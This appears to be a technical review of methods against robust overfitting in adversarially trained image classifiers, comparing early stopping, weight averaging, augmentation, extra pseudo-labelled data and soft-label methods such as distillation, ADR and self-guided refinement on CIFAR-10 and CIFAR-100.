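Many published "best" figures come from checkpoints that researchers chose by test accuracy. This biases these figures upward, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. If 20 checkpoints were equally robust and had independent sampling errors of 0.5 points, the best would look about 0.9 points better than it was. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the actual bias is smaller.

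In Rice and colleagues' run, the two ways of choosing a checkpoint gave results 0.2 points apart. This gap includes both the luck in the lower figure and any real loss from choosing a slightly worse checkpoint, so neither can have mattered much there. The danger is greater when the test set has only 1,000 images, or when a method with a smooth accuracy curve is compared with one whose accuracy fluctuates.

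### When clean and robust accuracy disagree

Clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so no checkpoint is best at both. The choice depends on how many attacks the trainer expects. If a share p of the inputs are attacked images and the rest are clean,

expected error = (1 − p) · clean error + p · robust error.

For the CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues under the ℓ∞ limit, training to the end instead of stopping at an earlier checkpoint lowered clean error by 0.5 points and raised robust error by 8.2. If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, the two checkpoints have the same expected error when 0.5(1 − p) = 8.2p, or p ≈ 0.06. The earlier checkpoint is better if attackers alter more than about 6% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, where clean error fell by 1.4 points and robust error rose by 6.7, the break-even share is about 17%.

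This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. An operator who fears a few deliberate attacks on important decisions should keep the more robust checkpoint even if attacks are rare. An operator who expects almost no attacks might ask whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists clean accuracies between 82% and 94% for robust CIFAR-10 models, compared with 99.4% for its ordinary reference model. That difference is much larger than the half point between the two checkpoints.

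### Other regularisers and TRADES

Rice and colleagues tested whether other standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They tried penalties on large weights (ℓ1 for absolute values and ℓ2 for squares), cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. They also tried pseudo-labelling, adding 500,000 unlabelled images and having an ordinary classifier label them. The table gives robust test error for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best setting they found for each method.

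| Method | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Pseudo-labelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Weight penalties, cutout and mixup did not beat early stopping when used without it. The weight penalties removed robust overfitting completely only when they were so strong that the model learned too little. Combining any of these methods with early stopping improved on early stopping alone by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error.

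Pseudo-labelled images were the exception. Their final robust error looks poor because it swung by more than 4 points between the last epochs, not because it rose steadily. These swings are much larger than the test set's sampling error, so some checkpoints really were better than others, and early stopping could find the better ones.

The training method TRADES also depended on early stopping. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear improvement over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public code to the end, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last. (Their own, slightly stronger attack raised the best figure to 45.0%.) Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and 20-step attack reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from comparing an early-stopped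 model with one that had trained too long.

The choice between TRADES and plain adversarial training matters much less than the choice of checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues later found a small advantage for TRADES when both methods used early stopping. They chose checkpoints on separate images and tested them with a stronger set of attacks. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy, while ten runs of plain training averaged 50.8% (standard deviation 0.2 points). But TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points, and plain training came within 0.1 points of TRADES's robust accuracy when the perturbation limit in training rose from 8/255 to 9.6/255.

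### How weight averaging works

Early stopping keeps the weights of a single moment. Late in training the weights still move around from batch to batch, and their mean may be a better model than any one of them. In stochastic weight averaging (SWA), all the collected weights count equally. When the n-th set of weights θ arrives, the trainer updates the average θ̄ by

θ̄ ← ((n − 1)/n) · θ̄ + (1/n) · θ.

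An exponential moving average (EMA) favours recent weights instead:

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ.

The decay τ is a number slightly below 1. In the usual version, training continues from θ, and only evaluation uses θ̄. The method needs memory for a second copy of the weights but requires no extra attacks.

The usual justification is that an averaged model approximates an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. Write each set of weights as θ̄ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is its distance from the average. If the distances are small, the logits are roughly

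f(x; θ̄ + dᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + ∇f(x; θ̄) · dᵢ.

The differences between each model's weights and the average θ̄ add up to zero, so averaging the logits of all the models cancels the last term and leaves f(x; θ̄). A single network with the averaged weights can then replace the ensemble. Rebuffi and colleagues rely on adversarially trained models' tendency to be locally linear. But that property usually concerns small changes to the image, and this argument needs linearity in the weights.

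In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights raised the robust accuracy of early-stopped models by 1.4 percentage points, or by 0.7 with extra training images. The averaged model stayed near its peak robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so stopping a little too early or too late did less harm.

### Why the average also overfits

Rebuffi and colleagues used an exponential moving average of the weights, with a decay of 0.999 and batches of 512 images. The weights from k steps ago have a share of 0.001 · 0.999ᵏ in this average, so the average age of the weights is about 1,000 steps. That is about ten epochs on CIFAR-10, where an epoch takes about 98 steps at this batch size. As training continues past the best checkpoint, the share of good weights in the average gradually shrinks.

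| Epochs since the best checkpoint | Share of the average from that checkpoint and earlier |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% |

Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two thirds of the way through, which left 133 epochs for the weights from before the cut to lose their influence on the average. As this suggests, the averaged model's robust accuracy slowly fell after the cut when the images were padded and cropped in the ordinary way. Averaging delays robust overfitting but does not prevent it, so an averaged model also needs early stopping. The held-out test should use the averaged weights, since their best epoch may differ from that of the latest weights.

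An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights with decay τ covers about B / ((1 − τ) · N) epochs, where B is the batch size and N is the number of training images. A decay copied from another paper can therefore cover a very different number of epochs if the batch size differs.

| Experiment | Batch size | Decay | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, main setting | 512 | 0.999 | 10 epochs |
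| Gowal and colleagues, final models without extra images | 512 | about 0.9975 | 4 epochs |
| Stutz and colleagues, longest average | 128 | 0.9975 | 1 epoch |
| Stutz and colleagues, shortest average | 128 | 0.98 | 0.13 epochs |

### Training from the average

Hwang and colleagues went further by using the averaged weights during training. They started from a plain adversarially trained model at epoch 100. At the end of each epoch, they replaced the current weights with the average of the weights from every step of the latest four epochs. The next attacks therefore targeted a model close to the one they would eventually use. They also quadrupled the learning rate so that the weights would vary more.

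After the weights are replaced, the batch normalisation layers' stored statistics are out of date. Recomputing them on attacked images would require another round of attacks every epoch. Hwang and colleagues found that using clean images instead gave similar final results, which surprised them because attacked images should produce different statistics.

On CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18, their full method reached 58.6% robust accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 53.0% for plain training at its best checkpoint. Averaging accounts for only part of this gain, because the full method also sampled misclassified training images three times as often as others. Without that extra sampling, it reached 56.1%. The remaining gain of about 3 points over plain training includes the effect of the higher learning rate.

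Favouring misclassified images also makes the PGD figures less trustworthy. MART's loss similarly emphasises such images, and Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to produce models that resist weak attacks better than strong ones. In an extreme case, accuracy fell from 71.1% under 20-step PGD to 60.6% under their full set of attacks. Hwang and colleagues ran PGD with 1,000 steps, which lowered their model's accuracy only from 58.6% to 58.1%, but they did not report AutoAttack results.

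*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses the average more cautiously to address catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in single-step training. It keeps a weight average as a safe point and resets the model to it only when a robustness check shows that a reset is needed. Constantly pulling the model towards the average, even at moderate strength, ruined training because it also held back useful learning. This may not apply to multi-step training, where Hwang and colleagues successfully reset the model at every epoch, but it is a reason to test any method that feeds the average back into the model.

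### Why CutMix makes averaging more useful

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that weight averaging works best when the averaged weights are all about equally robust. To test this, they used image augmentations that slow or stop the late decline in robust accuracy, such as CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a piece of another. Without averaging, a Wide ResNet trained with CutMix had about the same peak robust accuracy as one trained with padding and cropping, but its accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut. With averaging, the CutMix model's robust accuracy kept rising to the end of training.

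The table gives robust accuracy under a strong combination of attacks, with early stopping in every case.

| Augmentation | Latest weights | Averaged weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% | 7.5 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5.0 |

The 52.5% for CutMix follows from another comparison in the paper. Pooling the predictions of two separately trained CutMix models gave 56.4%, 3.8 points more than a single model.

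The difference between the last two rows fits well with the idea that a group of models gains most when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. The three snapshots with 888 separate errors each came from such a run. They had about the same total accuracy but failed on different images. With padding and cropping, a longer average adds variety but also includes more weights that have already overfitted. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the decay and found that accuracy with padding and cropping peaked at a decay of 0.9925, which covers only 1.4 epochs. With CutMix, a longer average was always better.

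The first row is harder to explain, because training without any augmentation should overfit the most, yet averaging helped it more than it helped CutMix. Gowal and colleagues also found that averaging helped less with extra images, even though those images reduce overfitting. Averaging may have a separate benefit, such as smoothing out noisy weights before the learning rate drops, which would help most when the unaveraged model is poor. The decay experiment is good evidence that overfitted weights spoil a long average, but low overfitting alone is not enough to predict a large gain.

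These results also explain why Rice and colleagues saw so little benefit from cutout and mixup, which they tested without averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues agree that the augmentations do not raise the peak in that case. With averaging, cutout and CutMix both improved on padding and cropping, while mixup gained only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys fine detail that a robust model needs, whereas pasting a patch preserves the detail within each region.

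CutMix improved robust accuracy for all six architectures tested, from 1.8 points for a ResNet-18 to 3.6 for a large Wide ResNet. The ResNet-18 lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy while the Wide ResNets gained some, possibly because a small network doesn't have enough capacity for the harder images CutMix produces. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. SVHN photographs often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

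### Adding pseudo-labelled images

In Rebuffi and colleagues' runs with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, robust overfitting disappeared even without weight averaging. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

The most likely reason is that the model could no longer memorise its training set. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the model trained with extra images still misclassified 43.2% of attacked training images at the end of training, close to its test error and about four times the plain model's share. Its last checkpoint was as good as its best, so early stopping brought no improvement.

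Gowal and colleagues filled half of every batch with CIFAR-10 images and half with extra ones. Over the whole run, the model still saw each original image about 200 times, as often as in their standard run without extra data, but it saw each extra image about 20 times. Fitting a peculiarity of one original image is harder when ten times as many extra images as originals also change the weights. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the extra data also add label noise in the ordinary sense, but wrong labels evidently do less harm when the model can't memorise them.

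More images help only if they resemble the original ones. Gowal and colleagues used the unlabelled photographs that a classifier assigned most confidently to a CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 images to 59.1% with 500,000, then was 58.9% with a million. The second half-million brought no visible benefit. Gowal and colleagues attribute the small drop to less relevant images, but it is no larger than the variation between runs. Increasing the share of extra data in training to seven extra images for every three originals added almost another point.

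### Flatness and calibration of averaged models

Weight averaging became popular partly because the mean of several nearby solutions should lie near the centre of a flat region. Stutz and colleagues' measurements on adversarially trained models do not support this explanation.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Plain | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Robust test error, final | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| Robust test error, early-stopped | 54.6% | 53.0% |
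| Robust test loss, final | 3.91 | 3.84 |
| Robust test loss, early-stopped | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Average-case flatness measure, final | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Worst-case flatness measure, final | 6.48 | 5.98 |

Average-case sharpness rose slightly and worst-case sharpness fell, but both changes are smaller than the noise in these measures. Weight averaging therefore lowered robust error without making the minimum measurably flatter.

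The gain in robust error is uncertain. The table shows the best of four decays, and two of the others gave a higher error with early stopping (56.3% and 58.0%) than the plain model did. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images. By the end of training, the learning rate had fallen to a thousandth of its initial value, and even the longest average covered only about one epoch. The weights can hardly have changed during that epoch, so the averaged and latest weights should have been almost the same. Much of the 2.8-point difference at the end of training probably comes from variation between training runs.

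None of these averaging experiments reports ECE, so the effect on calibration is still largely assumed. The nearest measurement is robust loss, which depends on both accuracy and confidence. At the end of training, averaging lowered it by only 2%. Among early-stopped models, the longest average lowered it by 12%, but the three shorter averages matched or exceeded the plain model's loss. Early stopping alone reduced the loss far more, and Li and colleagues also reported lower ECE at the best checkpoint than at the final one.

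The assumption that averaging improves calibration comes from comparing it with ensembling. Suppose there are two classes, and one snapshot favours the correct class by a logit margin of 3 while another favours the wrong class by 2. Their confidences are 0.95 and 0.88. Their average favours the correct class by 0.5, with a confidence of only 0.62. But if both snapshots favour the wrong class by 3, so does their average, and its confidence is still 0.95. Averaging can therefore reduce overconfidence only on images where the snapshots disagree. It may do little late in training if the snapshots make the same confident mistakes.

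A trainer who needs reliable confidence should compare the ECE of the averaged weights and the latest weights on held-out attacked images. When several checkpoints have nearly the same robust accuracy, it is sensible to choose the one with the lowest robust loss. Some methods combine averaging with distillation, in which the model learns from another model's soft labels. These methods can change confidence more directly.

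### What the most robust models use

Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, an EMA, a smoother activation function and a network with 267 million weights. They reached 57.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without extra images, and 65.9% with them. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the accuracy without extra images to 60.1% by adding CutMix. This combination remains a reasonable starting point for someone who has only the original training set.

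The highest scores since then have come from models trained on generated images. In an older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, on Carlini's page *Initial Query*, the top two models are from 2023, score 71.1% and 70.7%, and were both trained on 50 million synthetic images. The leaderboard does not list weight averaging, so we can't tell from it how much averaging contributes to these scores. Progress has been slow since 2023. *Auto-ART* (2026) still uses the 70.7% model as its state-of-the-art example, and Huang and colleagues' 72.0% is only slightly higher.

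The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which better synthetic images let models reach a given robustness with less compute. That earlier work also estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

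Training with extra data has not become standard on larger images. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, 29 used none. For such models, early stopping, augmentation and averaging are still the most accessible remedies, but they were tested mainly on small images, and the gains on ImageNet may differ.

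## Softening the training labels

Early stopping and weight averaging leave the training labels unchanged. Hard labels on attacked images may cause some of the overfitting and overconfidence, so other methods replace them with soft labels, which assign some probability to classes other than the labeled one. The soft labels can come from a fixed rule, a separately trained network or the model's own earlier predictions. On CIFAR-10, the better methods remove most of the late drop in robust accuracy and raise the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points. Their effect on calibration is less clear, because labels that are too soft can make a model underconfident.

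### Uniform label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share r of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

label = (1 − r) · hard label + r/K for every class.

With ten classes and r = 0.2, the true class gets 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. For a soft label q, the cross-entropy is −Σₖ q(k) log p(k), where p(k) is the model's probability for class k.

Smoothing the labels limits how far large logits can reduce the loss. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the true class's logit rises above the others. The loss with the smoothed label reaches its minimum of 0.87 when that gap is 3.7, which gives a confidence of 0.82. If the gap grows to 10, confidence exceeds 0.999 and the loss rises to 1.80.

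In *Soften to Defend*, label smoothing with r = 0.2 raised a ResNet-18's final AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.2% to 44.6%, but its best accuracy only from 47.7% to 48.4%. Early stopping with hard labels therefore did better than label smoothing without early stopping. Li and colleagues also prove that mixing some amount of the uniform distribution into the labels reduces the information about the labels stored in the weights. The result holds only up to an unspecified constant, so a trainer can't use it to choose how much to smooth.

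The main weakness of label smoothing is that it gives every wrong class the same probability, even though some resemble the correct class more than others. An attacked picture of a cat may look slightly like a dog, but it hardly ever looks like a truck. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, warn that heavy smoothing makes classes harder to tell apart and can lead to gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because the attack gets no useful gradient. They also cite earlier work in which uniformly random label errors damaged robustness about as much as deliberately chosen ones, while human annotators' errors did less damage. People presumably confuse similar classes more often than unrelated ones, so a better soft label would give similar classes more probability.

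### Distillation and temperature

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities show which classes it finds similar. Because a well-trained teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one class, the trainer usually divides its logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. If the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, which is softer but still ranks dog above truck. The trainer then mixes these probabilities with the hard label:

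label = λ · teacher's probabilities + (1 − λ) · hard label.

With T = 2 and λ = 0.5, a picture of a cat gets the label (0.81, 0.12, 0.07).

Distillation doesn't always make the student less confident, although some researchers treat it as a refined form of label smoothing. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) compares the two methods on four classification tasks, without adversarial training, and presents evidence against equating them. Each experiment was run with a single random seed, but this matters little to the argument, which requires only one case in which distillation makes the student's predictions less spread out. Wu, Wang and Chen raise the related concern that, in adversarial training, a teacher trained on hard labels may make near-certain predictions for some images, and the student can inherit that certainty. Anyone using distillation to reduce overconfidence should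 therefore measure the student's confidence directly.

### Two teachers and averaged weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with stochastic weight averaging. Their code loads two teachers that the user has to train first, one with adversarial training and the other with ordinary training. As AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* explains, the training loss is a weighted sum:

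loss = w₁ · (adversarial training loss) + w₂ · (distillation loss from the robust teacher) + w₃ · (distillation loss from the ordinary teacher).

Chen and colleagues reported gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. These ranges cover five datasets, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation limits, and three training methods (PGD, TRADES and a single-step attack). They also tested their models on adversarial images generated using other networks. Creating these images doesn't require the tested model's gradients, so they would probably still fool a model that only appeared robust because its gradients were useless to an attacker. They concluded that this problem, called gradient masking, did not explain their gains.

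The ranges don't show how much each component contributed. Dong, Liu and Shang partly answered this by rerunning the method with a pre-activation ResNet-18. They also tested a version with a different temperature and mixing ratio, which the table calls "tuned". Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-10, clean at best checkpoint | SVHN, best | SVHN, final |
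|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.4% | 41.4% | 82.7% | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| Robust teacher | 48.8% | 46.3% | 82.9% | not given | not given |
| Robust teacher, tuned | 49.1% | 48.8% | 84.3% | not given | not given |
| Both teachers and averaging | 50.0% | 49.9% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| Both teachers and averaging, tuned | 50.0% | 50.1% | 84.7% | 50.6% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust teacher alone raised final robust accuracy by about 5 points. Adding the ordinary teacher and weight averaging raised it by another 3.6 points and removed nearly all of the decline late in training. These additions also produced most of the gain in clean accuracy. The ordinary teacher is plausibly the source of that gain, but averaging can help too. In Wu, Wang and Chen's ResNet-18 experiments, averaging alone raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.7% and best robust accuracy from 48.8% to 49.9%.

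The original settings worked less well on SVHN, where they prevented most of the decline but left the best checkpoint no more robust than plain training did. Dong, Liu and Shang also found that the untuned method didn't consistently prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 when they changed the averaging settings. The method's success in the table therefore depends partly on when averaging starts and how long a period it covers.

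### Choosing the temperature and the mixing ratio

The untuned runs used a temperature of 2 and gave the robust teacher a weight of 0.5. Dong, Liu and Shang chose both values for the tuned runs using held-out attacked images. They aimed to make the soft labels match the true label distribution, which also minimises the expected cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, they selected a temperature of 1.47 and a weight of 0.8. With these values and only a robust teacher, the late decline was about a quarter of a point, compared with 5.9 points in plain training.

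The formula Dong, Liu and Shang give for choosing the temperature and weight has a problem. It mixes the image's assigned label into the prediction it scores, so if that label is correct, the loss is always lowest when the teacher's weight is zero. It is safer to copy the method by trying several temperatures and weights and comparing robust accuracy on held-out images. They also ran such a search, and its best values agreed with their automatic choice.

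For the picture of a cat with teacher logits of 4, 2 and 1, the tuned label is (0.78, 0.15, 0.07), close to the untuned one. The two settings differ much more when the teacher is wrong. If the logits are 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, the untuned label of (0.62, 0.31, 0.07) still gives cat the highest probability, while the tuned label of (0.35, 0.58, 0.07) gives dog the highest.

The tuned settings prevented robust overfitting better, even though some of the resulting labels favoured the wrong class. One possible reason is that the student no longer has to memorise images that the teacher couldn't learn. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that late progress on the training set came largely from such hard images. Dong, Liu and Shang did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that a single temperature and ratio can improve the labels on average without correcting each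 one.

### Labels from an averaged model

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), the method of Wu, Wang and Chen, does not need a separately trained teacher. The teacher is an exponential moving average of the model's own weights. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Run the averaged model on the clean images and divide its logits by the current temperature. Softmax then gives the probabilities P.
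2. Start with the scheduled weight λ for these probabilities. If the averaged model predicts the wrong class, reduce the weight to λᵢ = λ − (P(predicted class) − P(true class)), or to zero if the result is negative.
3. Compute the label as λᵢ · P + (1 − λᵢ) · hard label.
4. Use this label both to generate the attack and to compute the training loss.

On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 along a cosine curve while λ, the weight on the averaged model's probabilities, rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The averaged model has learned little at first, so a high temperature keeps its probabilities nearly even. Later, the lower temperature shows more clearly which classes the model treats as similar, and the higher λ gives these similarities more influence.

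The table continues the example of a picture of a cat. All triples are in the order cat, dog, truck.

| Stage | Averaged model's logits | Probabilities P | Weight λᵢ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 4, 2, 1 | 0.57, 0.26, 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 |
| End of training | 4, 2, 1 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 |
| End of training, wrong prediction | 2, 4, 1 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.08 |

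In the last row, a weight of 0.95 would have given dog 0.60 and cat only 0.27. Reducing the weight keeps the true class on top, and this works for every image. If d is the averaged model's probability for its wrong prediction minus its probability for the true class, the true class leads that prediction in the final label by

(1 − λ)(1 + d) + d²,

which is always positive when λ is below 1. If the weight reaches zero, the label is simply the hard label.

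The first two rows also show that, for the same logits, the label can become slightly softer even as the temperature falls, because the rising weight has a larger effect.

ADR labels depend only on the clean image, but under the label-noise explanation, the right label changes as the attack changes the image. Wu, Wang and Chen justify their choice by showing that a robust model's predictions change little under attack, so the same soft label can be used for an image and its attacked versions. If that is right, part of the benefit may come from representing ambiguity already in the clean image.

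On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ADR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the final one. The late decline shrank from 5.6 points to 3.2, but early stopping is still necessary. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 24.95% to 26.87% at the best checkpoint and from 19.66% to 24.23% at the final one. The CIFAR-10 gain was also stable. Over five runs of each method, accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 54.9% with ADR and 52.6% without it, and the standard deviations were below 0.2 points.

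ADR helps less when other remedies are already in place. With weight averaging, it raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points. With averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), it added 0.5 points for the ResNet-18 and only 0.25 for a Wide ResNet, whose clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When TRADES also replaced plain adversarial training, ADR lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 51.3% to 50.6%. Wu, Wang and Chen attribute this to TRADES already using the model's own soft predictions as targets.

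ADR's advantage over distillation from a separate teacher is also smaller than it first appears. On CIFAR-100, ADR alone reached a robust accuracy of 26.87%, compared with 26.70% for the best of three methods with separate teachers. The 28.50% that Wu, Wang and Chen give for ADR in their comparison is for ADR combined with averaging and AWP. ADR's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require training a robust teacher first.

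### Self-guided label refinement

Self-guided label refinement, the method in *Soften to Defend*, averages the model's predictions instead of its weights. At each update t, it blends the current predictions on the clean image x and its attacked version x′, adds the result to a running average p̃, and mixes that average with the hard label:

f̃ₜ = λ · f(x) + (1 − λ) · f(x′)

p̃ₜ = α · p̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · f̃ₜ

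label = r · p̃ₜ + (1 − r) · hard label.

Here f gives the model's probabilities, λ sets the balance between the clean and attacked images, and α controls how slowly the average changes. Suppose the old average for a picture of a cat is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the new blended prediction is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). With α = 0.9, the average becomes (0.62, 0.285, 0.095). With r = 0.2, the label is about (0.92, 0.06, 0.02).

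These formulas require a separate average for each training image, which takes up little memory on CIFAR-10 (500,000 numbers). They are a better guide for implementation than the algorithm listing in the supplement to *Soften to Defend*. The loss in that listing compares the model's prediction on the clean image with p̃ₜ, which leaves out both the attack and the hard label.

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

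| Training method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.7% | 40.2% | 82.4% |
| Label smoothing | 48.4% | 44.6% | 84.3% |
| Two teachers and weight averaging | 49.3% | 49.4% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.6% | 49.9% | 81.1% |
| Penalty for leaving the average prediction | 50.6% | 49.6% | 82.8% |
| Self-guided label refinement | 51.2% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

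Self-guided refinement raised final robust accuracy by 10 points. About two thirds of that gain came from preventing the decline late in training, and the other 3.5 points came from higher accuracy at the best checkpoint. The best result also rose from 51.2% to 54.3% on a larger network and from 22.7% to 27.5% on CIFAR-100.

Self-guided refinement leads the two methods just above it in the table by only about half a point, and Li and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. One of those two methods, a penalty that keeps predictions close to their running average, is the remedy that Dong, Xu and colleagues tested in their work on memorisation. It uses much the same information as self-guided refinement, so the similar results are not surprising.

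Li and colleagues also tested whether the refined labels reduce memorisation. They replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. With hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all of the training set, including the wrong labels. With refined labels, its training accuracy did not rise above the share of labels left untouched, and accuracy on the clean test set kept improving. This is good evidence that refinement makes plainly wrong labels harder to memorise, but the experiment did not test the milder mismatches that an attack may cause.

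### Calibration under PGD and Square

Li and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of plain adversarial training and self-guided refinement under PGD-10 and under Square, which uses only the model's outputs.

| Training | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | Square, best | Square, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Self-guided refinement | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

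At the final checkpoint, refinement reduced the ECE under both attacks, from 0.43 to 0.10 under PGD-10 and from 0.39 to 0.22 under Square. At the best checkpoint, it reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.11 under PGD-10 but raised it from 0.07 to 0.20 under Square. Someone who already uses early stopping therefore can't assume that refinement will improve calibration.

The exception is probably due to underconfidence. Accuracy is higher under Square because it is a weaker attack than PGD, and wrong predictions tend to be less confident because Square doesn't follow the gradient of the loss. Both effects reduce mean confidence minus accuracy. This should lower the ECE of an overconfident model, as it did for the plain model at both checkpoints. In an underconfident model, it widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the refined model's ECE rose at both checkpoints.

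This is an inference, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and Li and colleagues do not report mean confidence alongside accuracy. If it is correct, temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 would make the refined model more confident and could lower its ECE. The same temperature would probably not suit every attack. Li and colleagues also caution that calibration measured over a whole dataset can be misleading about the reliability of individual predictions.

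There is less evidence on how ADR affects calibration, although calibration was part of the motivation for it. Wu, Wang and Chen measured entropy, which is higher when a prediction spreads its probability over more classes. Models trained with ADR had higher entropy in general, including on CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to classes the models had never seen. High entropy is desirable on unfamiliar images, but we can't tell from entropy whether a model is well calibrated on familiar ones unless we also compare it with accuracy.

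### Costs and settings

| Method | Networks to train first | Extra predictions per batch | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | None | None | Share r |
| Chen and colleagues | One robust, one ordinary | One from each teacher | Temperature, loss weights, averaging schedule |
| Tuned self-distillation | One robust | One from the teacher | Temperature and teacher's weight |
| ADR | None | One from the averaged model | Start and end values of temperature and λ |
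| Self-guided refinement | None | One on the clean images | r, temperature, λ and α |

Training a robust teacher of the same size for the same number of epochs roughly doubles the total computation. An ordinary teacher adds much less computation because it trains without attacks. Methods without a separate teacher take little extra time. In Wu, Wang and Chen's CIFAR-10 runs with a ResNet-18, an epoch took 81 seconds with plain training, 83 with ADR and 92 with AWP.

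The best settings vary between datasets, and values from one method don't carry over to another. ADR eventually gives the model's own predictions a weight of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, whereas self-guided refinement worked best with a weight of 0.2. For CIFAR-100, Wu, Wang and Chen kept ADR's weights the same but lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1 during training, instead of from 2.5 to 2 as on CIFAR-10.

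### Signs of too much smoothing

A fall in clean accuracy is the easiest sign to spot. At a temperature of 1, Li and colleagues varied r, the weight of the averaged prediction.

| Weight r | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 82.4% | 43.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 78.5% | 52.7% |
| 0.8 | 69.1% | 48.3% |

Raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points and clean accuracy by 5, so someone who tracked only robust accuracy might have considered 0.6 acceptable. At 0.8, clean accuracy had fallen by more than 14 points.

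The same experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. When r is zero, the label is hard and the temperature should have no effect, yet robust accuracy was 43.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Unless the temperature also affected another part of training, differences of about 2 points can arise by chance. The difference between r = 0.2 and r = 0.4 is therefore too small to matter, but the collapse in clean accuracy at r = 0.8 is too large to be noise.

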